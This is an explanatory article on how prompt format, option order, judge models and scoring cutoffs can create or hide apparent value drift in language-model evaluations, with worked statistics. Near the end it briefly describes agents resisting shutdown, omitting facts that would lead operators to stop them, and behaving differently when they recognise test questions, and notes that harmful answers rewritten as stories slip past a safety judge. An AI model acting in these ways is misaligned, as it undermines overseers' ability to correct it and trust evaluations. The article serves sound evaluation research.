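# How Prompt Format and Judge Choice Can Create Apparent Value Drift in Language Model Studies

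## What a behavioral study measures and where the researcher must choose

Value drift is a lasting change over time in what an AI agent favours or tends to do. An agent here is a language model that acts on someone's behalf, often with tools, standing instructions and a memory of earlier work. Researchers look for value drift because an agent that behaved acceptably at release may not continue to do so. The provider can update the underlying model, a business can train it further for a special task, and biases that build up in the agent's own memory can lead it to depart from its original instructions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this last process as goal drift.

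Researchers cannot observe an agent's values directly, so they infer them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two methods. The first examines the model's internal activations, which outside evaluators of closed models cannot access. In the second, the behavioral method, researchers ask the model questions and have a second language model judge the answers. Most researchers use this method, which works for any model that accepts questions. A drift study repeats the measurement on the same agent in rounds called waves and compares the results.

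The comparison measures apparent drift, which is a difference in measured values between waves, whatever its cause. The cause may be value drift, chance, or a change in how the researchers measured. An agent's values can also change without the change appearing in the measurements.

### From one question to a drift estimate

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent accepts human control, and asks it, "Your operator has decided to shut you down halfway through a task. How do you respond?" The team could as reasonably have asked the agent to agree or disagree with a general statement about shutdown, or staged a simulated task in which a shutdown order arrives. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question. He also rules out chat questions that ask the model to do something it can't do in a chat, such as send an email.

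Next the team chooses a prompt format, meaning the layout and wording that can change while the question stays the same. It may let the agent answer freely or offer it options. If the team offers options, it must letter or number them and decide whether "I comply" comes first or last. The line identifying the operator can go in the system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) or in the user's message. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 27 papers that used language models as measuring instruments. The prompts varied in length and structure. Some used Markdown or white space to separate their parts, and many included phrases meant to constrain the reply, similar to "Answer with a number".

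The agent then gives one of many answers it could have given. A setting called temperature controls how far that answer strays from the most likely text. A researcher can set it to zero and take a single answer, or take several answers at 0.7, the value in Kaplan's experiments. If the model reasons before it answers, the researcher can also leave the reasoning on, cap it or switch it off. Kaplan allowed 8,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together, and asked again up to three times when the model used them all without answering.

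Answer extraction turns an agent's written reply into something countable. Some replies are hard to classify, as when the agent writes that it would stop, but only after asking whether the operator knows what is at stake. With lettered options, a program can search the reply for a letter, or the researchers can ignore the reply and take the letter the model rated most probable. Human coders can also classify replies, but more slowly. Desai and colleagues found a description of answer extraction in only 4 of the 27 papers. Researchers also need a rule for refusals. In one of the papers, they discarded material that set off a content filter, and in another they resampled until the model gave a number. If an agent refuses mostly on sensitive questions, discarding its refusals leaves those questions underrepresented in the result.

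Most teams give free-text answers to a judge, a language model that evaluates them by following a judge prompt, which contains instructions and a rubric. The judge can come from the agent's own model family or a different one, and it can sort answers into categories or grade them. Kaplan used one judge to sort replies to the shutdown questions into acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal, and another to grade replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). A weakness of the first judge was that it assigned a category even to replies that had misunderstood the question. Kaplan kept those replies in his main analysis and then checked the results without them, though it would have been just as easy to justify leaving them out from the start.

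To turn grades into verdicts, the researcher must choose a cutoff, the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, harmful or otherwise positive. On a seven-point scale, a team could count everything below the midpoint as misaligned, or everything below 6 if it is worried about half-hearted acceptance. Kaplan counts only plain acceptance as aligned, so the agent that wanted to ask a question first counts as misaligned, and he says that this is his own judgment. The choice can matter a good deal. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of conversations between simulated characters with assigned values, scored drift under a strict and a lenient scheme. For the model Gemma-4-E4B, 6.4% of the characters drifted under the strict scheme and 2.4% under the lenient one.

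The team must then decide whether to pool all answers or average within each question first, and whether to publish one overall score or a separate score for each value dimension, such as honesty or acceptance of oversight. It also has to decide what counts as an independent observation. Six paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so a team that counts them as six independent observations will overstate its precision. Kaplan therefore counts each underlying question as one observation.

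Last, the team compares the waves. It may compare results question by question, which removes the variation between easy and hard questions, or compare each wave's overall average. It may measure change from the first wave or from the previous one. It must also choose a statistical test and a threshold for calling a difference real.

A specification is one complete set of these choices: prompt format, option order, sampling settings, answer extraction, judge, judge prompt, cutoff and statistical test. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) describe a small example from conventional data analysis, where three ways to measure, two ways to process the data, three models and two estimation methods give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 routes from one question to an answer. For the shutdown question, two wordings, three prompt formats, two temperatures, two rules for refusals, three judges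 and two cutoffs give 144. Short and colleagues call a route defensible if a researcher could reasonably defend it in peer review as the only one applied. They add that options that are sound individually can be unsound together, so there may be fewer defensible routes than the multiplication gives.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions that researchers face while collecting and analysing data and can reasonably make in more than one way. These include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. One of their examples was reaction times. Among roughly 30 articles from a leading journal, those that excluded slow responses used cutoffs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs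 is necessarily wrong, so each is easy to justify after the fact.

To show how much this freedom can distort results, Simmons and colleagues set out to find statistical support for an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of .040. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, and researchers conventionally call a value below .05 statistically significant. The data were real and the statistical methods legitimate, but the researchers' initial account left out the flexibility they had used to get the result.

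They simulated 15,000 samples containing no effect and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses came out significant. The rate should be 5%, but it was 9.5% when a researcher could choose between two outcome measures and their average. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant gave 7.7%, the option of adjusting for gender gave 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four options would find a false effect 60.7% of the time.

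Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about the best decision and the wish for a significant result, not to malice. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance, and that people thought this was wrong in the way that jaywalking is wrong.

### Forking paths

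In that account, a researcher tries several analyses and keeps the one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that forking paths, the defensible analyses a researcher could have run, raise the risk of false findings even if the researcher ran only one.

The usual p-value calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data. Let y be the data, φ the choices about exclusion, coding and comparison, and T the test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes T(y; φ), and the p-value has its usual meaning. Someone who fishes computes T under many different φ and publishes the best result. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a case in between, T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single test but different data would have led to a different one. The 5% error rate describes what would happen over all the data sets that could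 have turned up, so the usual calculation no longer gives that rate in this case.

A team running a drift study might plan a single comparison between two waves. In the second wave, a tenth of the answers are refusals, nearly all of them to one badly worded question. The team reasonably drops that question, runs its test and finds drift at p = .03. If the refusals had been spread across all the questions, the team would have kept every question and scored refusals as a separate category, which would also have been reasonable. The team ran only one test and hid nothing, but the p-value is still not valid because it doesn't account for the analysis the team would have run on different data.

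Researchers who meet this criticism tend to answer that they had their hypothesis beforehand. Gelman and Loken discussed one such case, a study claiming that women near peak fertility are more likely to wear red or pink. They believed the researchers' reply that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, but thought it did not help, since one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. A pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. The definition of peak fertility was open as well. This study compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25.

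A better reply is that the analysis naturally followed the data, because a paper should describe what the researchers found. Gelman and Loken sympathised, but pointed out that anyone who says this can no longer use the p-value as evidence and should treat the finding as exploratory. Gelman later added, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), that choices in preparing the data create forking paths just as choices in the analysis do. This matters a lot for language model studies, because researchers apply extraction rules, refusal rules and cutoffs before they run any statistical test.

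### Why drift studies are exposed

Gelman and Loken note that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise, because the various defensible analyses then mostly agree. Drift studies tend to lack these conditions. Kaplan opens with a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% and asks whether that is a change at all. Scoring a handful of answers differently could create or erase the rise.

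Many studies also track several value dimensions at once. If a team tests seven dimensions at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, assuming the tests are independent. Kaplan began with seven dimensions and continued with the two that changed most clearly in a preliminary run. Because he picked them after seeing the data, he wrote new questions for both and published only the results from the new questions.

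Measuring change over time gives the researcher more choices to make. Earlier researchers compared versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023, or tested the same model name twice, two months apart. Between tests, a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, whether it serves as the agent or the judge. By the second test, the researchers have also read the first set of answers and may have thought of a better prompt.

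Adding another wave of human participants requires money, ethics review and weeks of recruitment, which limits how many variations researchers try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) catalogues the choices researchers make, from model selection through to reporting, and notes that one more configuration of an AI experiment takes "seconds and pennies". Ordinary benchmark tests are also cheap, but their fixed questions and standard metrics leave less to choose. Experiments on agents are both cheap and flexible, and a published paper need not show how many configurations came before the final one. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, methods and analyses before the data exist.

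### Random variation and the effect of a specification

Two kinds of error enter a measured rate, and they respond differently to more data. Random variation comes from the draw: ask the same agent the same question twice and the answers may differ. Over n independent answers per wave, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

Kaplan's figure rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers per wave, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36 percentage points, so the rise is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 answers per wave, the standard error falls to about 0.11 points, so the same rise is 4.4 standard errors and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

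Changing the judge between waves can raise the measured rate of misalignment even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the new judge marks as misaligned one answer in every 200 that the old judge would have passed. The measured rate then rises by half a percentage point. With 1,000 answers, the rise is hard to tell from noise. With 10,000 it looks like a solid finding, and with a million it looks beyond dispute, although the agent's values have not changed. More answers give a more precise estimate of these two judges' results, but they don't show what a third judge or another prompt format would have given. Learning that requires varying the specification itself. Researchers can do this systematically with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every specification in a stated set of defensible ones.

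Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that the usual error bars understate uncertainty because they leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the phrasing of the prompt. This understatement "worsens with more data" because the part of the error that researchers compute shrinks as they collect more answers, while the part they leave out stays the same size.

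## How measurement choices produce drift that is not there

Apparent drift can have several causes at once, so it helps to write it as a sum:

apparent drift = true change + change in specification bias + change in reaction to style + sampling noise

or D = ΔV + ΔB + ΔR + ΔE, where Δ means the second wave minus the first. V is the true rate, for instance the share of answers that a careful panel of people would call misaligned under the team's own definition. B is the specification bias, meaning how far a specification's readings lie above or below V on average when the agent writes in its usual style. R is any further error that arises because the judge grades some styles of answer differently from others. E is the luck of the draw.

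Suppose an agent gives misaligned answers 5% of the time in both waves. In the first wave, the team's specification overstates the rate by one point, so the team measures 6%. Before the second wave, the team switches to a judge that overstates the rate by three points. The agent's answers have also become longer, which adds another point, and random variation lowers the result by half a point. The team now measures 8.5% and reports a rise of 2.5 points, although the true rate has not changed. From the two measurements alone, the team cannot tell how much of the rise came from a real change in the agent, the new judge, the longer answers, or chance.

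A team can produce false drift by selecting a specification in which noise happens to look like drift, by changing the specification between waves, or by keeping a fixed judge whose scores shift in response to a harmless change in the agent.

### Selecting a specification

Take the case where neither the agent nor its style has changed, and the team applies each specification identically in both waves. Only noise remains, and a single test at the 5% level reports drift one time in 20. A team with 12 specifications and one value dimension has 12 chances. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

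1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Testing ten value dimensions under twelve specifications each gives 120 tests. If there is no drift and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or about 99.8%. Twelve is a small number of specifications compared with the 144 that the shutdown question allowed.

In practice the tests are correlated, which lowers these figures. Two judges that grade the same stored answers share the same sampling error, so if one judge's scores show a rise, the other's probably will too. If all 12 tests always agreed, the probability would fall to 5%. For 12 normally distributed test statistics, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair gives about 32%, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about 13%. Tests that differ only in the judge or the cutoff tend to correlate strongly because they can reuse stored answers. Changing the prompt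 format or temperature requires new answers with their own sampling error, which weakens the correlation.

A team that reads the answers before picking a single specification runs the same risk, for the reason Gelman and Loken gave. The better its reading of the answers predicts which of the 12 specifications will give a significant result, the closer its false-positive rate gets to that of a team that ran all 12 and kept the best.

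Selection also exaggerates the size of a change. Messing gives a formula for the expected inflation when a developer tries K configurations and reports the highest score. It multiplies the average maximum of K standard normal draws by the standard deviation across configurations. For K = 12, the average maximum is about 1.6. If each specification estimates drift with an independent standard error of 2 points, the largest of the 12 estimates will be about 3.3 points too high on average. Picking a value dimension because it moved has the same effect. Kaplan saw a drop of about 18 points in one dimension in his preliminary run and 12 points when he measured it again with new questions. The second estimate was within the first's margin of error, but he notes that some shrinkage is normal when a dimension is chosen this way.

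Teams that monitor an agent continuously can also find drift that is not there if they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested what he calls the industry's default practice for monitoring a judge, rerunning a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window of judge scores every time a new score arrives. A z-test divides a difference by its standard error, and the result is significant at this level if it is beyond about 1.96 in either direction. On streams where nothing changed, the procedure raised a false alarm 75% of the time for ratings of assistant replies and 67% of the time for ratings of summaries. When Li did change the judge partway through a stream of assistant replies, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. Each test had a 5% error rate, but running hundreds of tests made at least one false alarm much more likely.

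### Changing the specification between waves

Selection exploits noise, so a fresh sample will usually expose it. The bias from a changed specification survives a fresh sample.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. A judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and the agent's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15. The team counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the measured rate is

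Φ((cutoff − mean) / standard deviation) = Φ((30 − 55) / 15) = Φ(−1.67) ≈ 4.8%.

Before the second wave, the provider updates the judge, and the new version scores every answer 5 points lower. The agent's answers are as good as before, but their mean score is now 50 and the measured rate is Φ(−1.33), or 9.1%. If the team had set its cutoff at 50, the same update would have raised the rate from 37% to 50%.

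| Misaligned means | Rate, old judge | Rate, new judge | z with 200 answers per wave | z with 1,000 answers per wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a score below 30 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| a score below 50 | 37% | 50% | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The true change is zero in every cell of the table. At the cutoff of 30, a team with 200 answers per wave would report no significant change, but the difference becomes significant at about 260 answers per wave, and at 1,000 the p-value is near 0.0001. A team that doubts its first result and collects five times as much data will therefore become more confident in a false finding.

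The cutoff also affects how alarming the finding sounds. The team could report that misalignment has nearly doubled if the cutoff is 30, but only that it has risen by about a third if the cutoff is 50. Yet the rise in percentage points is three times as large at 50, because many answers lie within 5 points of a cutoff near the middle of the distribution and few lie that close to one in the tail. Moving the cutoff between waves has the same effect as replacing the judge. If the team had kept the old judge and raised its cutoff from 30 to 35, it would also have measured 9.1%.

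Five points out of 100 is a modest shift. When Li gave an unchanged judge model a stricter scoring prompt, most average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale. Changing the judge prompt can shift a measured rate even more. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of a judge prompt. A team that used the most lenient version in one wave and the harshest in the next would have measured 24 points of drift in a fixed set of answers.

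A new prompt format also adds to ΔB, but by changing what the agent writes. Regrading both waves' stored answers with one judge removes the false drift caused by changing judges, but not the false drift caused by changing formats, because the new format has already affected the stored answers.

### A fixed judge and a harmless change in the agent

False drift can appear even if the team doesn't change how it measures. An update may make an agent write longer answers or use headings and bullet points without changing what it favours. If the judge grades the new style differently, ΔR is no longer zero.

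In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with human graders because the material it grades has changed. The change may come from new user behavior, new application policies or a new mix of cases. Li uses the same term for a change in the judge itself. Freezing the judge prevents only the change Li describes, so the other kind needs a different remedy.

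Judges react to style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. He scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so a judge with no preference would score 0. GPT-4o scored 0.10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, and the other three fell in between. To check whether Markdown was just easier to read, he asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

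Even the direction of length bias depended on the judge. Soumik expanded answers to almost three times their length without improving the content. On the same scale, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, a clear preference for the longer answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter one. If an agent becomes wordier, a team using one judge could measure an improvement while a team using the other measures a decline. The effect could be smaller in drift studies, where judges usually grade one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, as these judges did.

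*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no such advantage for length in one check on single answers. Among 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, longer refusals scored as slightly more harmful, with a correlation of 0.21 between length and harmfulness score. But 96.3% of the refusals had the safest possible score, so there was little room for length to improve the scores.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested judges that label single answers as harmful or safe. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news items and stories. New human annotations of the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original ones. A judge from the HarmBench safety benchmark missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. It wrongly flagged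 22% of the safe answers in their original form and 14% as stories. In total, it flagged 55 of the original answers and 39 of the stories, so the share of harmful answers appeared to fall by 16 points even though people found the two versions equally harmful. Another judge, LLaMA Guard, flagged slightly more of the stories than of the originals. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges tested.

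### When a judge's bias cancels

Kaplan argues that when a judge is less capable than the model it rates, this mostly doesn't matter for detecting drift. A drift study checks whether a fixed measurement has changed between two versions of a model. The judge must understand what makes an answer aligned well enough to rate it, but its biases cancel in the comparison as long as they are the same before and after. In terms of the sum, if B is the same in both waves, ΔB is zero, however large B is.

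A constant bias in a judge's average scores does not affect the measured change between them. A judge that always scores 10 points too high would record a real fall from 55 to 50 as a fall from 65 to 60, which is still 5 points. A team with a mediocre judge may therefore do better to keep it than to replace it with a good one halfway through a study.

The judge's bias cancels less completely once a cutoff turns scores into a rate. With a cutoff of 30, the real fall in score from 55 to 50 raises the measured misalignment rate from 4.8% to 9.1% under an unbiased judge, but only from 1.0% to 2.3% under the generous judge. The generous judge's bias is the same in both waves, yet it removes more than two thirds of the measured change. With 1,000 answers per wave, it lowers the z-statistic for that change from 3.8 to 2.3.

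Judges that give only yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out algebraically. Let θ be the true share of misaligned answers, s the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

p = θs + (1 − θ)f.

If s and f stay constant between waves, then

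p₂ − p₁ = (s − f)(θ₂ − θ₁).

If the true rate does not change, a judge with constant error rates will measure no change, which supports Kaplan's argument that constant bias does not create drift. But a real change will look smaller, because it is multiplied by Youden's index (J). This equals s − f, where s is the share of hazardous answers the judge catches and f is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how models respond to prompts designed to get around their safety training, missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so its J is 0.836 − 0.379, or about 0.46. If the true share of hazardous answers rose from 10% to 20%, this evaluator would report a rise from 42.5% to 47.0%. A team would need about nine times as many answers to establish that rise as it would with a perfect judge. The benchmark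 grades systems against a fixed reference, which, according to its documentation, should absorb part of the shared error.

Kaplan's argument fails when s or f depends on the agent's style. If the true rate stays at θ but the judge's error rates change, the measured change is

p₂ − p₁ = θ(s₂ − s₁) + (1 − θ)(f₂ − f₁).

When misalignment is rare, nearly all answers are acceptable (1 − θ is close to one), so changes in how often the judge wrongly flags them account for nearly all of the false drift. For example, an agent that is misaligned 1% of the time might start adding long caveats to its answers. If the caveats lead the judge to flag 3% of acceptable answers instead of 2%, the measured rate rises by about one percentage point, roughly as much as if the agent's true misalignment rate had doubled and the judge had caught every case.

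There is evidence that a judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it is grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) computed 90% confidence intervals from uncorrected verdicts. These intervals nearly always contained the true value for one pairing of judge and model, but never did for several others. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, the models were about equally accurate, but both judges' verdicts still showed a significant difference. Using the same judge for both models therefore did not make its errors cancel. Errors this large may be unusual in a drift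 study, because two different models probably differ more in style than one agent does between two waves.

Kaplan supports his argument with a null test that compares two samples from an unchanged model. The difference should be zero whatever errors the judge makes, and in his data it was, within the noise. But both samples have the same style, so the test shows that the judge's errors cancel when style stays constant, but not how a change in style would affect the judge's scores.

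A ceiling also stops a judge's bias from cancelling out when scores are compared. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge that is one point too generous gives a 7 to answers that deserve a 6 or a 7. If half of an agent's answers slip from 7 to 6, the true average falls by half a point but the measured average doesn't move. Kaplan met this limit with his graded judge, which gave 97% of one model's replies the top score. A ceiling can also distort comparisons between value dimensions. If an agent gets equally worse at honesty and at accepting oversight, but its honesty started well above the highest level the scale can register, the team will conclude that only its acceptance of oversight has drifted.

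Kaplan names two limits. The first is that the scores miss any change that the judge cannot detect or that none of the questions test. For example, an agent might begin to omit facts that would make its operator stop it, and a judge that sees only the final answer cannot detect the omission. The second limit, which Kaplan considers more serious, is that if an agent recognises test questions and behaves differently on them, any behavioral measurement that uses those questions fails, however capable the judge.

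### How the same errors hide real drift

Any term in the sum can be negative, so a measurement change can also cancel out real drift. If the answers of the agent with a mean score of 55 become 5 points worse while the provider switches to a judge that is 5 points more generous, the team will measure 4.8% in both waves. Collecting 10,000 answers per wave would only give it a narrow confidence interval around no change.

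A change of style can hide drift in the same way. Of 100 original answers, 50 were truly harmful, and the HarmBench judge flagged 55. Suppose an agent switched to a narrative style, and the judge's error rates on narrative answers stayed as Eiras and colleagues measured them. The number of harmful answers would then have to rise from 50 to 82 before the judge flagged 55 again.

Selective reporting can also hide real drift, because a developer who hopes to show that an update was harmless has an incentive to report a specification that finds none. Suppose an agent has changed and each of 12 specifications has an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Correlation between the tests lowers this figure, but a single finding of no drift is still weak evidence if the developer could have picked it from many results.

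Sampling noise alone can hide small changes. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% in his opening example. With 500 answers per wave, a team would detect it roughly one time in six. Paraphrases increase the number of answers needed, because in Kaplan's data they multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

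## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the model fixed

If a researcher asks a model the same question in two prompt formats and the results differ by more than chance, the format caused the difference, because the model did not change. Such experiments show how much false drift a team could create by changing its prompt between waves of a study. Most of them measure accuracy on exam-style questions, which have right answers, and few measure values or alignment.

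### Punctuation and layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published an early and much-cited measurement in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only features that should not affect a prompt's meaning: the separator after a word such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, capitalization, and the style of list numbering. A set of rules they call a grammar generates every allowed combination. They define a model's spread on a task as its accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst.

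Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take too many evaluations, so the FormatSpread tool treats each format like a slot machine with an unknown payout, where a correct answer is a win. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy, with its uncertainty, and draws a random value from each estimate. It tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, updates that estimate and repeats. It uses half its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same number equally among the formats came within 4 points.

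Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also showed substantial spreads. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a maximum spread of 88 points, and GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

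A spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy in a set of formats, so it tends to grow as more formats are tested. A team that changes its format once between waves will usually see a smaller difference. If accuracy across formats follows a normal distribution, the expected range of ten draws is about 3.1 standard deviations, and the expected difference between two draws is about 1.1. A spread of 7.5 points across ten formats would then imply a typical difference of just under 3 points between two formats picked at random.

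Sclar and colleagues also measured the effect of changing a single element, such as one separator, which is closer to what might happen by accident between waves. When they took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, 11% of these changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. The share was 24% when they instead required the model's reply to begin with the expected answer.

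Their comparisons between models are closer to a drift study, since an agent before and after an update is in effect two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least 2 points under a second format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A team could therefore have reported with confidence that either model was better, depending on the format it used.

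### Option order and option labels

Researchers who use multiple-choice questions also have to choose the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options in five sets of questions for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. They reported accuracy gaps of about 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders. On commonsense questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 84.3% in the original order, 94.6% in the best order and 71.7% in the worst.

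These gaps are much larger than a team would get by reordering its options once. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka picked the best and worst order separately for each question, knowing the right answer. The gap is therefore the share of questions on which some reordering could change whether the model was right. With a single reordering, some answers would change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and many of these changes would cancel out.

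One proposed explanation is that the order of the answer options matters when a model is uncertain between two or three plausible ones. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, which suggests that the effect depends partly on the questions themselves. If this explanation is right, value questions should be especially vulnerable, because many are written so that more than one answer is reasonable.

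A model that favours the first option may be responding to its position or to its label, "A". In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two preferences in 20 models. They first measured the combined effect by moving every correct answer to the same position and letter. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 scored highest (74.2%) when the correct answer was always C and lowest (60.9%) when it was always D.

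To separate the effect of the label from that of position, they shuffled the letters, so that the four options might be labeled B, D, A, C from first to last. In a second experiment, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the options' contents. To measure bias, they calculated the share of questions a model got right when the correct answer was A, and likewise for B, C and D, then took the standard deviation of the four shares. A model without a preference would score close to 0. GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 points on MMLU with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias was tied to the labels.

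Position still mattered for some models without the letters. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias, and two LLaMA-2 models saw their bias rise slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Removing the letters also meant that Zheng and colleagues had to score the open models by comparing the probabilities of whole answers instead of the probabilities of four letters. Part of the fall in bias could come from that change in scoring.

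Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, disputed part of this account. Zheng and colleagues had moved options and labels around together and taken the result as evidence against position preference. When Alzahrani and colleagues ran this test on 11 models, the effect on bias varied so much that they called it inconclusive. They also replaced the letters with other symbols, including rare ones with no natural order. Accuracy fell for every model and most became more biased, so the familiarity of the letters does not fully explain label preference.

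Alzahrani and colleagues were mainly concerned with leaderboards. On MMLU, changing the answer symbols, fixing the position of the correct answer or changing the scoring method moved models by up to eight places out of 11. Yi-6B fell from third to seventh or eighth under two of these changes, while Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B never moved more than a place or two. Ranks can exaggerate an effect because models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. When the researchers shuffled the options in three subjects, changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 8.3 points to a rise of 6.0. If those subjects supplied about 300 questions, one score near 35% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so chance could account for some of the movement.

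### Newer models on exam questions

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) later repeated the test of moving the correct answer, using exam questions on teaching. Some models chose D too rarely, but their scores on the ordinary version of the test were very close to their average over all four positions. The ordinary version had roughly equal numbers of correct answers at A, B, C and D, so choosing D too rarely made a model miss some questions and helped it on others.

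Changing the instructions and labels around a question also matters less than the early results suggest, at least for average scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had a language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models answered more than 93% of the questions correctly, which leaves limited room for variation, but the standard deviation was still only 1.0 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which answered 83% correctly.

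An exam can spread its correct answers evenly over the letters, which protects the score from a preference for any one letter. Most value questions lack this balance. In a questionnaire about shutdown, "I comply" may be the first option every time, so any preference for the first option raises the measured compliance rate. Suppose an agent has no settled answer to 30% of the questions and picks the first option on 70% of those. These questions add 21 points to its compliance rate if compliance is listed first, but only 9 if it is listed second. A team that moves compliance from first to second between waves will measure a 12-point fall in an unchanged agent, as large as the drop that Kaplan measured with his new questions.

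### Surveys of values

Political tests were an early target of this criticism. Röttger and colleagues (2024) compared forced choices with open answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites that study for the finding that small changes in phrasing can shift answers by more than the differences between preferences.

Khan and colleagues tested cultural values in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, using 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114.

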